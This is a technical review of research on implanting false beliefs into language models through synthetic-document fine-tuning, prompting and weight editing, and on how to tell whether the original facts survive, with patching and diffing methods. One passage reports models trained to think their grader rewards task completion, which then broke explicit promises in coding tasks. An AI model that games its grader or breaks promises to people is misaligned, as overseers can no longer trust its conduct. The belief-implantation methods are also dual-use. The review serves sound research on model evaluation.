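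For each question, they measured the log-odds of the true answer against the false one, and counted the belief as flipped when the log-odds fell below zero. They also classified written answers as correct, false or ambiguous, meaning neither. When 10% of the text was false, 5–9% of answers were false. This rose to 27–33% when half the text was false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% was. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for 50% and above, which its results don't support. Ambiguous answers mostly stayed between 25% and 35%, so false answers largely replaced correct ones.

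Preferences held steady over many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and then flipped abruptly. When all the text was false, a shift appeared after about 1,000 of some 12,000 training steps. Part of this abruptness may come from the measure, since a preference that drifts smoothly still flips when it crosses zero.

The experiment also provides a real example of a misleading average. With 10% false text, the 3-billion-parameter model's final layers favoured the true answers by a comfortable margin on average, but 8% of its answers were false. The many unaffected questions outweighed the few whose answers had flipped.

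The paper concludes that repetition replaced the original facts inside the models, but its evidence on individual layers is less clear. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the preference for false answers was concentrated in the last dozen of 36 layers, and for some questions the model preferred the true answer until then. The appendix suggests that training may have damaged the final selection of an answer more than the stored knowledge, which would be closer to suppression.

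**Spread across prompts.** The paper prints the answers in all ten formats for one question, which asks what the rubber object that hockey players hit is called. The false answer is "ball" instead of "puck". At the first checkpoint where the answer had flipped, the model said "ball" in five formats. In four it described a disc, sometimes giving an accurate description of a puck without naming it, and in one it gave no answer. The original model already got the yes-or-no and multiple-choice versions wrong, so errors on those versions after training are weak evidence of what the training did. The formats were also fairly similar to the training text, which varied in the same ways.

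The researchers asked models to justify their false answers. Early in training, the models gave fluent reasons, for example that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. Later, they kept the false answers but began repeating themselves. The fluent reasons are weak evidence of belief revision, because the prompt gave the models the answer to defend.

Scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell from 0.53 to between 0.37 and 0.41 in the 3-billion-parameter model. The narrow training material is a likelier cause than the false content, to which the paper attributes the drop, because a copy trained on true text lost about as much as the others by the later checkpoints (0.15 to 0.17). Scores on a formal logic test rose in the largest model and fell slightly in the 3-billion-parameter model, which doesn't suggest that false belief simply spread.

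**Spread across languages.** Russian was the only language tested besides English. Correct answers became less common in both languages, but English answers converged on the falsehood while Russian ones were more often ambiguous. If English training had merely blocked the original answers in English, the Russian answers should have stayed correct. However, the Russian answers might also have become vaguer because training only on short English texts had damaged the models' Russian.

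### The reversal curse

A model that learns "A is B" can fail to answer "Who or what is B?" Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse and tested it with invented celebrities. A model trained on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey through Time*" may be unable to say who directed *A Journey through Time*. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that left-to-right training rewards the model for predicting B after A but never directly rewards it for predicting A after B.

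Later work found that other training methods can reduce the problem. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary next-token training with methods that hide parts of a sentence and train the model to restore them. Models trained the ordinary way scored near 0% on reversed facts in four datasets. On the invented celebrities, hiding words raised accuracy to 45% in a Gemma model and 86% in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Accuracy fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the name the reversed question asks for.

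They then compared the activations for each fact with those for its reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear probe could not reliably tell a fact and its reverse from certain other pairs of facts. The models seemed to have stored two separate entries, though the probe could have missed a more complex connection. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* that separate storage isn't inevitable. Models they trained from scratch on networks of related facts developed an internal structure that let them infer unseen reversals. Models without this structure failed to infer reversals or carry edits through to related facts.

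The reversal curse limits what a test of an implanted claim can show. A model taught that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics might still answer "the 100 metres" when asked what Noah Lyles won there. The original answer would then be stored separately and unchanged by training, rather than suppressed. To check, researchers can train one copy of the model on each direction of the claim and test both copies on both questions. If each copy's answers change only in the direction it was trained on, separate storage is a simpler explanation than suppression.

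### From one language to another

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, used 17 languages and 100 invented facts about the future, such as how people track their health in 2048. After fine-tuning on these facts in English, GPT-4o-mini answered 97% of reworded questions correctly in English but only 19% in Zulu. When the researchers taught the model one answer in English and a conflicting one in Turkmen, 90% of its answers to questions in Danish followed the English version. An implanted claim may therefore spread widely to other languages when it is taught in English, but hardly at all when it is taught in Turkmen.

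These facts had no original answer to replace. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* by editing known facts in Llama-3.1-8B. After English edits with AlphaEdit, the new answer was more probable than the original in 97% of cases in English, 90% in German, and 54% to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. The last figures are close to the 50% expected of a model with no preference, and the model may have known some of these facts poorly in Hindi before the edits. Taking the same measurement before editing would show how much the edits changed.

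Their explanation doesn't involve a block. Let r₁ be the change in activations that an edit makes for the English question, and r₂ the change that the other language would need. If a fraction α of the English change carries over, the shortfall is

g = r₂ − α r₁.

For ROME, an older editing method, α reached about 0.4 in German but stayed below 0.08 in Hindi and Urdu. Even a larger α would not have been enough, because much of r₂ was at right angles to r₁, the English change, and scaling r₁ cannot produce that part.

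Results are sometimes better. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that models could use memorised facts in other languages after further training on those facts with English prompts.

### The baseline from genuine facts

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can use ordinary knowledge from one language to answer questions in another in *ECLeKTic*. They wrote 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, then translated them into the other 11. Their transfer score is the share of the questions a model gets right in the original language that it also gets right in another. Four leading closed models of early 2025 scored 61% to 67%, and four smaller open models scored 17% to 40%. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred every fact it knew from German to Indonesian but only 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese.

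The script seems to matter more than the language. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) found that a shared script raised accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points in five reasoning models, while a shared language family made no significant difference.

Wikipedia is an imperfect guide to what a model has read, so Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, controlled the training data. They continued pretraining a small English model on Persian text after removing every sentence that mentioned certain people and places. Of the facts about these subjects that the model got right in English, it also got 39.9% right in Persian, choosing among five plausible options. With the full Persian text, the figure was 59.7%. A model with no Persian training scored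 26.0% on the whole set, so only a little knowledge had transferred from English to Persian.

A model may also fail to retrieve a fact that it could retrieve in another way. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) let models choose another language to reason in before answering. This raised accuracy by 15 to 16 percentage points on two question sets, compared with 6 to 7 points when models reasoned in the language of the question.

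An implanted claim that appears in 55% of the model's Hindi answers may therefore be transferring as well as any other fact. The fairest comparison is with invented claims taught in the same way, because Hindi recipes would already support a true claim about baking. If the invented claims appear in 60% of Hindi answers, the cake claim's failures are ordinary. If they appear in 95%, something is interfering with the cake claim in particular, most likely the original answer.

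### Blocked in English or stored separately

Suppose the cake model gives 450°F in English but still gives the original answer, 180°C, in Hindi. This is suppression if the model has a single store of baking knowledge that still holds the original answer, and a block that works only in English. But the model may instead have learned the temperature separately from English and Hindi recipes, so that training in English revised the English entry and left the Hindi one alone. That is closer to an in-between belief, since the model would be relying on a different answer in each language without suppressing either.

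Invented facts can help separate the two. Researchers could teach a model an original answer in English only, confirm that it also gives that answer in Hindi, and then contradict it in English. If the model still gave the original answer in Hindi, the knowledge it acquired from English would have survived the contradiction, since no Hindi text had taught it the answer. That would favour suppression. If it gave neither answer in Hindi, the contradiction would probably have damaged the original without replacing it.

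### Success in every wording

A model that gives the implanted claim in every format and language has learned more than a response to one question. It could still be suppressing the original answer if its training covered just as many contexts, as SDF can. Suppression triggered by the topic of cake temperatures would work in all of those contexts, and might also work in languages the training never used. If the model represents the topic in much the same way in English and Hindi, suppression can transfer between them as easily as a new belief can.

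Researchers can make the test harder by keeping whole formats and languages out of the training data. This helps detect changes that depend on memorised wording, but not a block that generalises to the new formats and languages. In Kaleem's experiment, paraphrases did almost nothing to distinguish models with suppressed answers from models that had never learned them.

Directly editing a model can add a new answer while leaving the original intact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME and a related method, MEMIT, work by distorting attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, so that the original facts stay encoded but no longer reach the output. A sparse mask fitted on a small number of edits also recovered the original answers for other edited facts. Such edits often fail to carry over to other languages, so they are not an example of suppression that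 passes every test. Even so, the mask recovered knowledge that the models' ordinary answers did not reveal.

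## Use of the claim in inference and tasks

Reworded and translated questions still ask for the same fact. Indirect tests instead give the model a problem whose solution depends on the fact without asking for it. They matter most after direct assertion training, which never trains the cake model to rely on 450°F when a question doesn't mention baking temperatures. If the model relies on 450°F anyway, it has learned more than how to answer questions about baking temperatures, whereas relying on 350°F shows that the original answer still guides some of its behaviour.

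### Consequences, estimates and practical tasks

The simplest indirect test is a question about a consequence one step away from the claim. For example, a researcher might ask whether a silicone mould rated to 425°F is safe for baking a sponge. The answer should be yes if the model relies on a baking temperature of 350°F, and no if it relies on 450°F. Neither answer has to contain a temperature, so a block on the word "350" would not interfere.

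Other questions take several steps of reasoning to get from the claim to the answer. Slocum and colleagues ask for Fermi estimates, which are calculations built from rough guesses. One example is a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. The claim's effect on the final number can be hard to detect. Suppose the model estimates how much heat an oven loses to a room at 70°F, and the loss is proportional to the difference in temperature. Raising the oven's temperature from 350°F to 450°F increases that difference from 280 to 380 degrees, so the estimate should rise by about 36%. If estimates from the fine-tuned model and from its predecessor each typically vary by a factor of two, a researcher needs about 80 from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Reading the assumptions in the model's working is quicker,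 if the model writes them down.

Practical tasks come closest to how people use models. The cake model might be asked to write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a recipe. These tasks can be less indirect than they seem, because the code must contain a temperature, and a model that has merely learned to write "450" wherever a cake temperature belongs will pass. A better task would have the model order baking tins from a catalogue that lists their heat limits, so that the temperature affects the order without appearing in it.

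### Results by method and type of claim

Slocum and colleagues ran all three kinds of test on their 24 claims, with Claude 4 Sonnet judging whether each reply fitted the false claim or the truth. Models applied the claims widely after prompting or SDF, but not after editing with AlphaEdit. In practical tasks, prompted and SDF models usually acted on the claim unless it was egregious, like the cake claim. Some claims affected answers to quite distant questions. For example, a model that had learned the inverse cube law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

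The results for events after the knowledge cutoff are less informative, because the unedited model already favoured many of the false versions. The researchers had chosen surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so a false version in which nothing happened seemed more plausible.

SDF models did well on the practical tasks, even though the tasks contained lists of tools and requirements and looked very different from the training documents. Prompted models also did well, although their weights were unchanged and they tended to abandon the same claims when challenged. A model's indirect use of a claim is therefore not enough to rule out suppression.

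The published transcripts show that SDF and prompting can produce very similar answers. One false claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. Its universe context included an invented researcher, a study of 14 million trades and a hedge fund whose predictions had improved by 23%. When asked whether a finance degree should include psychology and neuroscience, the SDF and prompted models both recommended these subjects and cited all three details in almost the same words. The edited model discussed both options without mentioning the claim.

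The recommendation follows from the claim, but the SDF model supported it mostly by repeating its training documents. Researchers can search those documents beforehand to find which consequences of the claim the documents don't mention.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* repeats the three tests with 25 claims and 22 questions about each, again noting whether the model cites its prompt. The original Qwen3-8B, given a false claim in its prompt, almost always cited the prompt when it used the claim. For most kinds of claim, the prompt-conditioned model drew consequences and made estimates without citing the prompt nearly as often as models trained by SDF on a single claim. In practical tasks, it cited the prompt far more often than the SDF models did.

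This measure separates prompted models from SDF models better than checking only whether they use the claim. It also automatically favours SDF, because a model that learned the claim from documents has no prompt to cite, whether it believes the claim or is suppressing its original answer.

### Ripple effects and neighbouring beliefs

Earlier research on editing facts directly in a model's weights dealt with a similar problem called ripple effects, where changing one fact should change others that depend on it. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues introduced the RippleEdits benchmark to test this. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates it with an edit that gives the musician Prince a different sibling. When asked what Prince's sibling does, the edited model should give the new sibling's profession. It should also name the new sibling when a question calls Prince "the founder of Paisley Park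 Records" or uses his full name. Unrelated facts about him should stay the same.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the benchmark to models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. After successful edits, two of these models scored only 0.33 and 0.50 on facts that followed logically from the edit, though these scores come from nine and eight edits respectively.

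*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that its method beat the strongest alternative on questions that chain several facts together, by 6.3% on chains of two facts and 15.8% on chains of four. But when a chain contained several changed facts, the method edited them together, so the model had to connect the changes but did not have to infer the others from the first. The universe context in SDF gives similar help by spelling out many of a claim's consequences.

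Another experiment used truth probes to test whether SDF changes neighbouring beliefs. The researcher trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on one of three false claims: the cake claim, the discovery of a dwarf planet called MakeMake II, or the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are. The probe's truth direction came from the difference between the average activations for true and false statements about Spanish–English translations. It averaged 93.5% accuracy on the 8-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning.

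For each claim, the researcher wrote 20 statements that the claim would make more likely, 20 negations of those statements and 20 unrelated statements. The table shows the average probability of truth that the probe assigned before and after training.

| Model and claim | Implanted claim | Statements it makes likelier | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, cake | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
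| 3B, dwarf planet | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| 3B, mathematics | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| 8B, cake | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| 8B, dwarf planet | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| 8B, mathematics | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

Scores for the more likely statements rose in all three runs of the smaller model but in only one run of the larger model. In the larger cake model, the claim reached only 0.47, so there was little reason to expect related statements to change. The dwarf planet claim already scored highly before training, which left little room for change. The smaller model's scores for unrelated statements shifted too, so some of the apparent spread to related statements may be a general disturbance of its scores.

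Training also made ordinary truths and falsehoods harder to tell apart. In the larger model, the gap between their average scores fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, and refitting the probe did not remove the effect. Training on neutral or truthful conversations left the gap almost unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so false content may not be the only cause. The narrowing would push scores towards 0.5, so it cannot explain why the scores for negations in the larger mathematics model fell from 0.54 to 0.28. That run is the best evidence in the experiment that a belief spread to related claims, although a probe cannot show whether the model would act on them.

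*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that drew such an inference in its written reasoning. The researchers had trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b to please OpenAI's leadership, then used SDF to teach it that European law favours list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse European law, and it started writing comprehensions. The researchers note that a new preference the model attributes to one authority may also simply spread to its representation of another.

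### From belief to action

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, an ICML 2026 paper, reaches a less favourable conclusion about SDF than Slocum and colleagues do. Models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted politically. The shift weakened on questions further from the training topics, but still affected the models' behaviour in a task designed to measure gender bias. Training other models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of their answers to directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in practical tasks. The paper concludes that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs taught as facts.

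The conflict with Slocum and colleagues is smaller than it looks because the two studies test different uses of a belief. A cake recipe needs a temperature, so a model that accepts 450°F can obviously use it. A model that learns more about the harms of factory farming may still plan the same menu unless it also gives those harms enough weight. Training on conversations in which a speaker takes sides teaches something closer to that weighting. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* similarly reports that fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on chats gave it traits that held in unfamiliar situations, but traits are also dispositions to act rather than factual claims. A fair comparison would require teaching the same claim in both formats and testing it on the same tasks.

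The training recipe also affects whether a model uses a claim in tasks. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that SDF reliably taught models claims that they could state when asked but often failed to bring up in practical tasks. The claims came up more often once the researchers removed the document tag and the ordinary web text, which are usually included to prevent over-mentioning, although recall stayed low in some tasks. A cake model that ignores 450°F in a task may therefore have learned to expect the topic only after the tag, rather than to suppress or reject the claim.

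Removing these safeguards creates the opposite problem. In one example from Slocum and colleagues, a model that had learned a false story about the approval of the drug Relyvrio brought up the drug's supposed trial results when asked how regulators generally assess drugs for rare neurological diseases. A model that mentions a claim this readily will score well on indirect tests without much inference. Researchers should also include questions on the same subject that the claim does not affect, such as which flour to use in a cake, and count how often the answers mention 450°F.

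Højmark and colleagues used their adjusted recipe to train two copies of a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 on opposite claims about whether its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards honesty or completing the task. They then gave both copies coding tasks that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise. The copy trained on the claim that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. The training documents described what the grader rewards but not how models respond, so the copies could not simply imitate behaviour they had read about.

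For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers attribute the difference to later training, which they think made the model give more weight to its grader, but the earlier checkpoint may also have absorbed the claims less well. In either case, a belief's effect on behaviour depends partly on the model's goals, so a weak effect in a practical task is poor evidence that the model rejects the claim, unless the claim would clearly help the model meet its goals.

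### Scoring indirect answers

Indirect answers are harder to grade than direct ones. Slocum and colleagues instructed their judge to mark a reply as ambiguous if it is unclear, contains substantial elements of both accounts or invents details that fit neither, and they leave these replies out of their belief rates. Sutradhar and Roger reused the same judging instructions.

Suppose one cake model gives 75 replies that fit 450°F and 25 that fit 350°F. Another gives 30 that fit 450°F, 10 that fit 350°F and 60 that are ambiguous. If the ambiguous replies are dropped, both models have a belief rate of 75%, although the second applied the claim in only 30% of its answers. The ambiguous replies may also be the best sign of an in-between belief, since a model that mixes 450°F with advice suited to 350°F would produce them. Sutradhar and Roger avoid the inflated rate by dividing by all the questions,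 but reporting all three counts would be better still.

A judge model also has to decide whether a reply uses the claim or only mentions something similar. Slocum and colleagues asked an edited model to improve a trading algorithm, and their request hinted at the implanted claim by mentioning that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels. The model proposed calculating Fibonacci price levels and looking for clusters of orders. The researchers classify this reply as not using the claim, which is reasonable because real traders use Fibonacci levels too, but a judge looking for the word "Fibonacci" might have decided otherwise.

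In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, one question has the model estimate how many years separate the founding of Facebook from the creation of Python "based on this account". With that wording, the model could answer from the story without accepting it.

Replies can also count as belief when their reasoning doesn't depend on the claim. One model's prompt described a newly found planet around the star Proxima Centauri. When asked how long a probe would take to reach it, the model correctly used the real distance to the star, which would be the same without the planet. Another model, told that the Hubble telescope was launched in 1992 instead of 1990, said that no space shuttle flew between the Challenger disaster in 1986 and the launch. That is wrong on either date, since shuttle flights resumed in 1988, but the reply mentioned 1992 and counted as belief.

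Weak reasoning can also look like disbelief. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. They then asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A model that replied only that Zorvathine melts below −10°C met their lenient standard but not their strict one, which required it to conclude that the vessel would melt.

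Models trained on a repeated statement could often recall the fact but not apply it, and longer training did not consistently help. They had no earlier answer about Zorvathine to suppress, although the claim conflicted with what they had learned about ordinary metals. Training on 24 varied questions that required only recall of the fact cut the gap between the two standards from 27.4 to 5.4 percentage points. Varied wording can therefore make a fact easier to use even when the training includes no examples of applying it.

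*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) found that a model that has learned to use even an ordinary fact in one task often fails to use it in others at the same point in training, and that the model relies on different sets of weights to use the same fact in different tasks. If the cake model states 450°F but writes an oven program with 350°F, it may have stored separate answers for the two tasks, as it might for two languages. Step-by-step reasoning engages some of the weights tied to other tasks, so researchers should run indirect tests both with and without it.

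Two comparisons help to separate disbelief from weak reasoning. The first gives the predecessor model the implanted claim in its prompt and asks the same questions. If the predecessor cannot work out that a mould rated to 425°F is unsafe at 450°F, the fine-tuned model's failure is weak evidence about its beliefs. The second, as with translation, uses the same training method to teach a copy of the predecessor an invented fact, such as the firing temperature of a fictional ceramic. If that copy applies the ceramic's temperature in most tasks while the cake model keeps returning to 350°F, the original answer is probably still competing with the new one.

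## Model comparison and restoring the original answer

Indirect tasks may suggest that 350°F is still competing with 450°F, but they can't show what inside the model keeps it from giving the original answer. To find out, researchers can compare the model with its predecessor, then change the fine-tuned model's internal state as it runs and see whether 350°F returns. Activations copied from the predecessor may bring the answer with them, so a stronger test is to switch off part of the fine-tuned model, which can only bring out what the model already contains.

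### What changed between the two models

Model diffing is the study of what changed between two models, such as a fine-tuned model and its predecessor. Researchers can compare the models' weights, activations or outputs.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method for comparing weights. The method subtracts the predecessor's weights from the fine-tuned model's in each layer, finds the directions in which the difference most strongly affects the layer's output, and looks for prompts whose activations line up with those directions. For the cake model, these would probably be prompts about baking.

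*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compares activations instead. It averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of unrelated text. Adding this average to a model's activations as it writes steers the text towards the implanted content. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) needs only output probabilities. It gives the model a vague opening and amplifies the difference between the two models' probabilities at each token. In models trained by SDF, this recovered exact names and numbers from the implanted claims.

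These methods are good at detecting that training taught the model 450°F. They provide much less evidence about whether the model still believes 350°F, because a model that suppresses the original answer and one that has revised it would both differ from the predecessor on baking.

Like an old truth probe, a comparison can mislead if fine-tuning has moved the representation it reads. To check for this, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* also fitted its Jacobian lens to each trained model. The falsity scores for false and true claims in the prompt tag still differed by at most 0.004, compared with about 0.53 in the original model, so a moved representation is unlikely to explain the low scores after training.

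### Patching step by step

Activation patching tests whether a difference between the models affects the answer. For the cake model, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the predecessor on "What temperature should I bake a cake at?" and save its activations.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on the same question and record the log-odds of "350" against "450".
3. Run the fine-tuned model again, but overwrite its activations at one layer and token with the predecessor's. The later layers then work from the replacement.
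4. Record the log-odds again and calculate how much of the lost preference for 350°F has returned.
5. Repeat this at other layers and tokens.

The recovery score is

R = (patched − fine-tuned) / (predecessor − fine-tuned).

Suppose the log-odds are 4.4 in the predecessor, −4.6 in the fine-tuned model and 2.6 after the patch. Then R = 7.2 / 9.0 = 0.8. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the predecessor's preference. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

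Researchers should report the probability of "350" alongside R, as with the release score for prefills. A patch that only removes the preference for 450°F still raises the log-odds to 0, which gives an R of 0.51.

### Importing an answer and releasing one

A high recovery score doesn't establish that the fine-tuned model kept the original answer, because the patch itself can supply that answer. For example, the predecessor's last-token activations in the last layer already encode "350". Copying them into the fine-tuned model gives a score of about 1 even if fine-tuning has erased every trace of 350°F.

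The unlearning study *TULIP* (2026) shows that this happens in practice. It pastes activations into a model that never saw the facts. In many other patching experiments, the receiving model already knows the fact, or nobody has checked whether it does, so its later layers may supply the answer themselves. *TULIP* finds that beyond a certain layer, which varies widely between inputs, the model that never saw the facts reads out the answer as well as a model that learned them. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) copied activations and weights from an original model into an unlearned one and scored how much knowledge came back. Such a score can help locate the changes that unlearning made, but imported knowledge can raise it too.

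The same control would work for the cake model. If the patch restores 350°F equally well in a copy that never learned that temperature, the answer came with the patch. A much higher score in the fine-tuned model would suggest that it had kept something of its own. (Recovery by further training raises a similar difficulty, because training can teach an answer as well as uncover one.)

Removing or damping a component adds no information about baking, so if the model answers 350°F again, the rest of the fine-tuned model must have supplied that answer.

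In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tried to restore the original answer in the Italian–English model Minerva-7B, with falsehoods placed in the prompt rather than trained into the weights. In 25 cases, the model repeated the falsehood although the Jacobian lens still detected the correct word in its later middle layers. Removing the direction associated with the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of these cases. Removing a random direction, the direction for an unrelated word, or the direction for the correct word restored it in none, so general disruption can't explain the result.

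They also removed the direction used by a truth probe that was 77% accurate, but this restored no correct answers. They take this as evidence that information can be decodable without controlling the output. The evidence is weak because there is no obvious reason why erasing a truth signal should make a model more truthful.

Patching in activations from a different question can also make a model give the right answer. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught a small model the capitals of fictional countries in sentences such as "The capital of X is Y." The model could complete that sentence but never gave the capital after "- Capital of X:". When the researchers replaced the activations just before the answer with those from the sentence the model could complete, accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3%. Activations from a sentence about a different country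 raised it to 95.1%, although they could not have contained the right capital. Random activations of the same size did not raise accuracy.

These models had a fact that one form of question failed to retrieve, but no contradicted answer to suppress. The experiment therefore shows how to detect a release, and that a released answer may not have been blocked. The invented scores below show how the same controls might work on the cake model. The probability of "350" is in brackets.

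| Change to the fine-tuned model | 350°F retained | 350°F destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer activations from the predecessor, same question | 1.0 (0.80) | 1.0 (0.80) |
| Activations from a question about roasting potatoes | 0.8 (0.60) | 0.1 (0.02) |
| A component that promotes 450°F removed | 0.8 (0.60) | 0.5 (0.01) |

Removing what fine-tuning changed can also be uninformative. A fine-tuned model's weights are its predecessor's weights plus a change, so subtracting the whole change restores the predecessor and all its answers. With LoRA, this only requires switching off the added matrices. A removal is informative if it is small, preserves most of what the model learned in fine-tuning, and doesn't depend on knowing the original answer.

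### Releasing answers from edited models

Research on directly edited models comes closest to meeting these conditions. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) breaks an edited weight matrix into simple components, ordered by size, and drops the largest components, which helps restore the model's original outputs. But the editing methods add a small matrix to the existing weights, so dropping the largest components may come close to subtracting the edit.

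The mask in *One Mask to Rule Them All* is more selective. It reversed more than 70% of edits it had not been fitted to, so it could not have stored their original answers. Edits made with the mask applied succeeded 38% of the time, down from 98% without it, which suggests that the edits depend on the mechanism the mask disables.

In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) recovered original answers without changing the edited models' weights. They trained a prefix of 16 artificial tokens on 1,000 edited facts to bring back the original answer when placed before a question. They then tested it on 1,000 other edited facts, using three models and five editing methods. With the prefix, the edited model's top prediction matched that of the unedited model 80.07% of the time, compared with 49.0% for a prefix made of ordinary text tokens.

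Because the prefix worked on facts outside its training set, it probably helped the models produce answers they already stored instead of supplying the answers itself. How it did so is less clear, because in models edited with MEMIT it reduced the measured contribution of the edit by 64% to 87%, but by similar amounts for the facts it recovered and those it didn't. It also raised unedited models' average accuracy at recalling facts from 35.8% to 55.1%, so part of its effect must be a general improvement in recall. Testing the prefix on models that never learned the facts would show how often it only produces a good guess.

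These results make retention after direct editing very plausible. They transfer less well to SDF, which may change a model in many places.

### Superficial editing

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to ordinary questions but returns to the original answer when certain text comes first. In their example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The model then completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but completes it with Biden when the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

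One study tested seven editing methods with three kinds of prefix: a Wikipedia summary of the original answer, the original answer repeated several times, and a question containing it. On one dataset, edits to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct succeeded 94.9% of the time with PMET and 100% with AlphaEdit, by the usual measure. After the Wikipedia summary, the PMET-edited model gave the original answer 70.3% of the time and the AlphaEdit-edited model 72.5%. After the question, the rates were 39.3% and 34.5%.

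These figures come from a test set of facts already known to be prone to reversion. The researchers edited facts with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, tried the prefixes, and kept only the cases where the original answer came back. They tested the other methods on those same facts, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often edits are superficial in general.

Copying could also explain some of the reversions, since every prefix names or describes the original answer. Even a model that had never known who was president might be more likely to say "Joe Biden" after reading the name several times. The study has no control prefix that names somebody else. For the cake model, the 275°F control suggested for prefills would be the equivalent control.

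Copying also complicates the study's account of the mechanism. Xie and colleagues traced the reversions partly to attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, in the later layers. These heads carried the original answer to the position where the model chooses its next word. Setting their output to zero in LLaMA3 models edited with ROME reduced the original answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6%, but raised the new answer's probability only from 16.5% to 20.7%.

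The heads evidently contribute to the reversions, but they may be retrieving the answer from the prefix rather than from the model's stored knowledge. Xie and colleagues also found directions in the heads' weights that decoded to the original answer far more often than to the new one. However, they selected those directions for their effect on the original answer, so some difference was to be expected.

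Direct copying is less likely to explain the results of a smaller experiment on unlearning, because it used optimised strings of text to draw out the forgotten answers. Removing the most important 10% of directions in the relevant heads reduced the answers' probability from 54.0% to 29.0%. But optimisation can still build hints about an answer into a string. The study shows convincingly that a model with a high edit score can still revert easily to its original answers, but it doesn't establish that the edited models held those answers independently of the prompts.

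### Models trained on both answers

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) avoided the copying problem by training the conflict into the weights. They invented 2,000 people and wrote two biographies for half of them, identical except for one contradictory detail, such as the person's university. They trained one copy of each model on all the biographies and another on a version without the contradictions. The universities and companies had randomly generated names, so a model could not guess them.

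In GPT2-XL, both copies grew steadily more certain of an answer through the middle layers. From layer 40 of 48, the copy with conflicting facts became less certain, while the other kept growing more certain. The other models showed a similar pattern, so the conflict occurs near the output.

When the conflicted model gave the second answer, the researchers then tried to switch it to the first. They either imported activations from the conflict-free model or set the corresponding attention heads to zero. The table shows how often each method succeeded when the researchers used only heads that strongly supported one of the two answers. The real-world conflicts came from a dataset of facts paired with altered versions.

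| Model | Invented people: imported | Invented people: removed | Real-world facts: imported | Real-world facts: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 66.5% | 66.9% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80.1% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 40.9% |
| OPT-2.7B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 46.6% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.9% | 81.7% | 15.2% | 20.3% |

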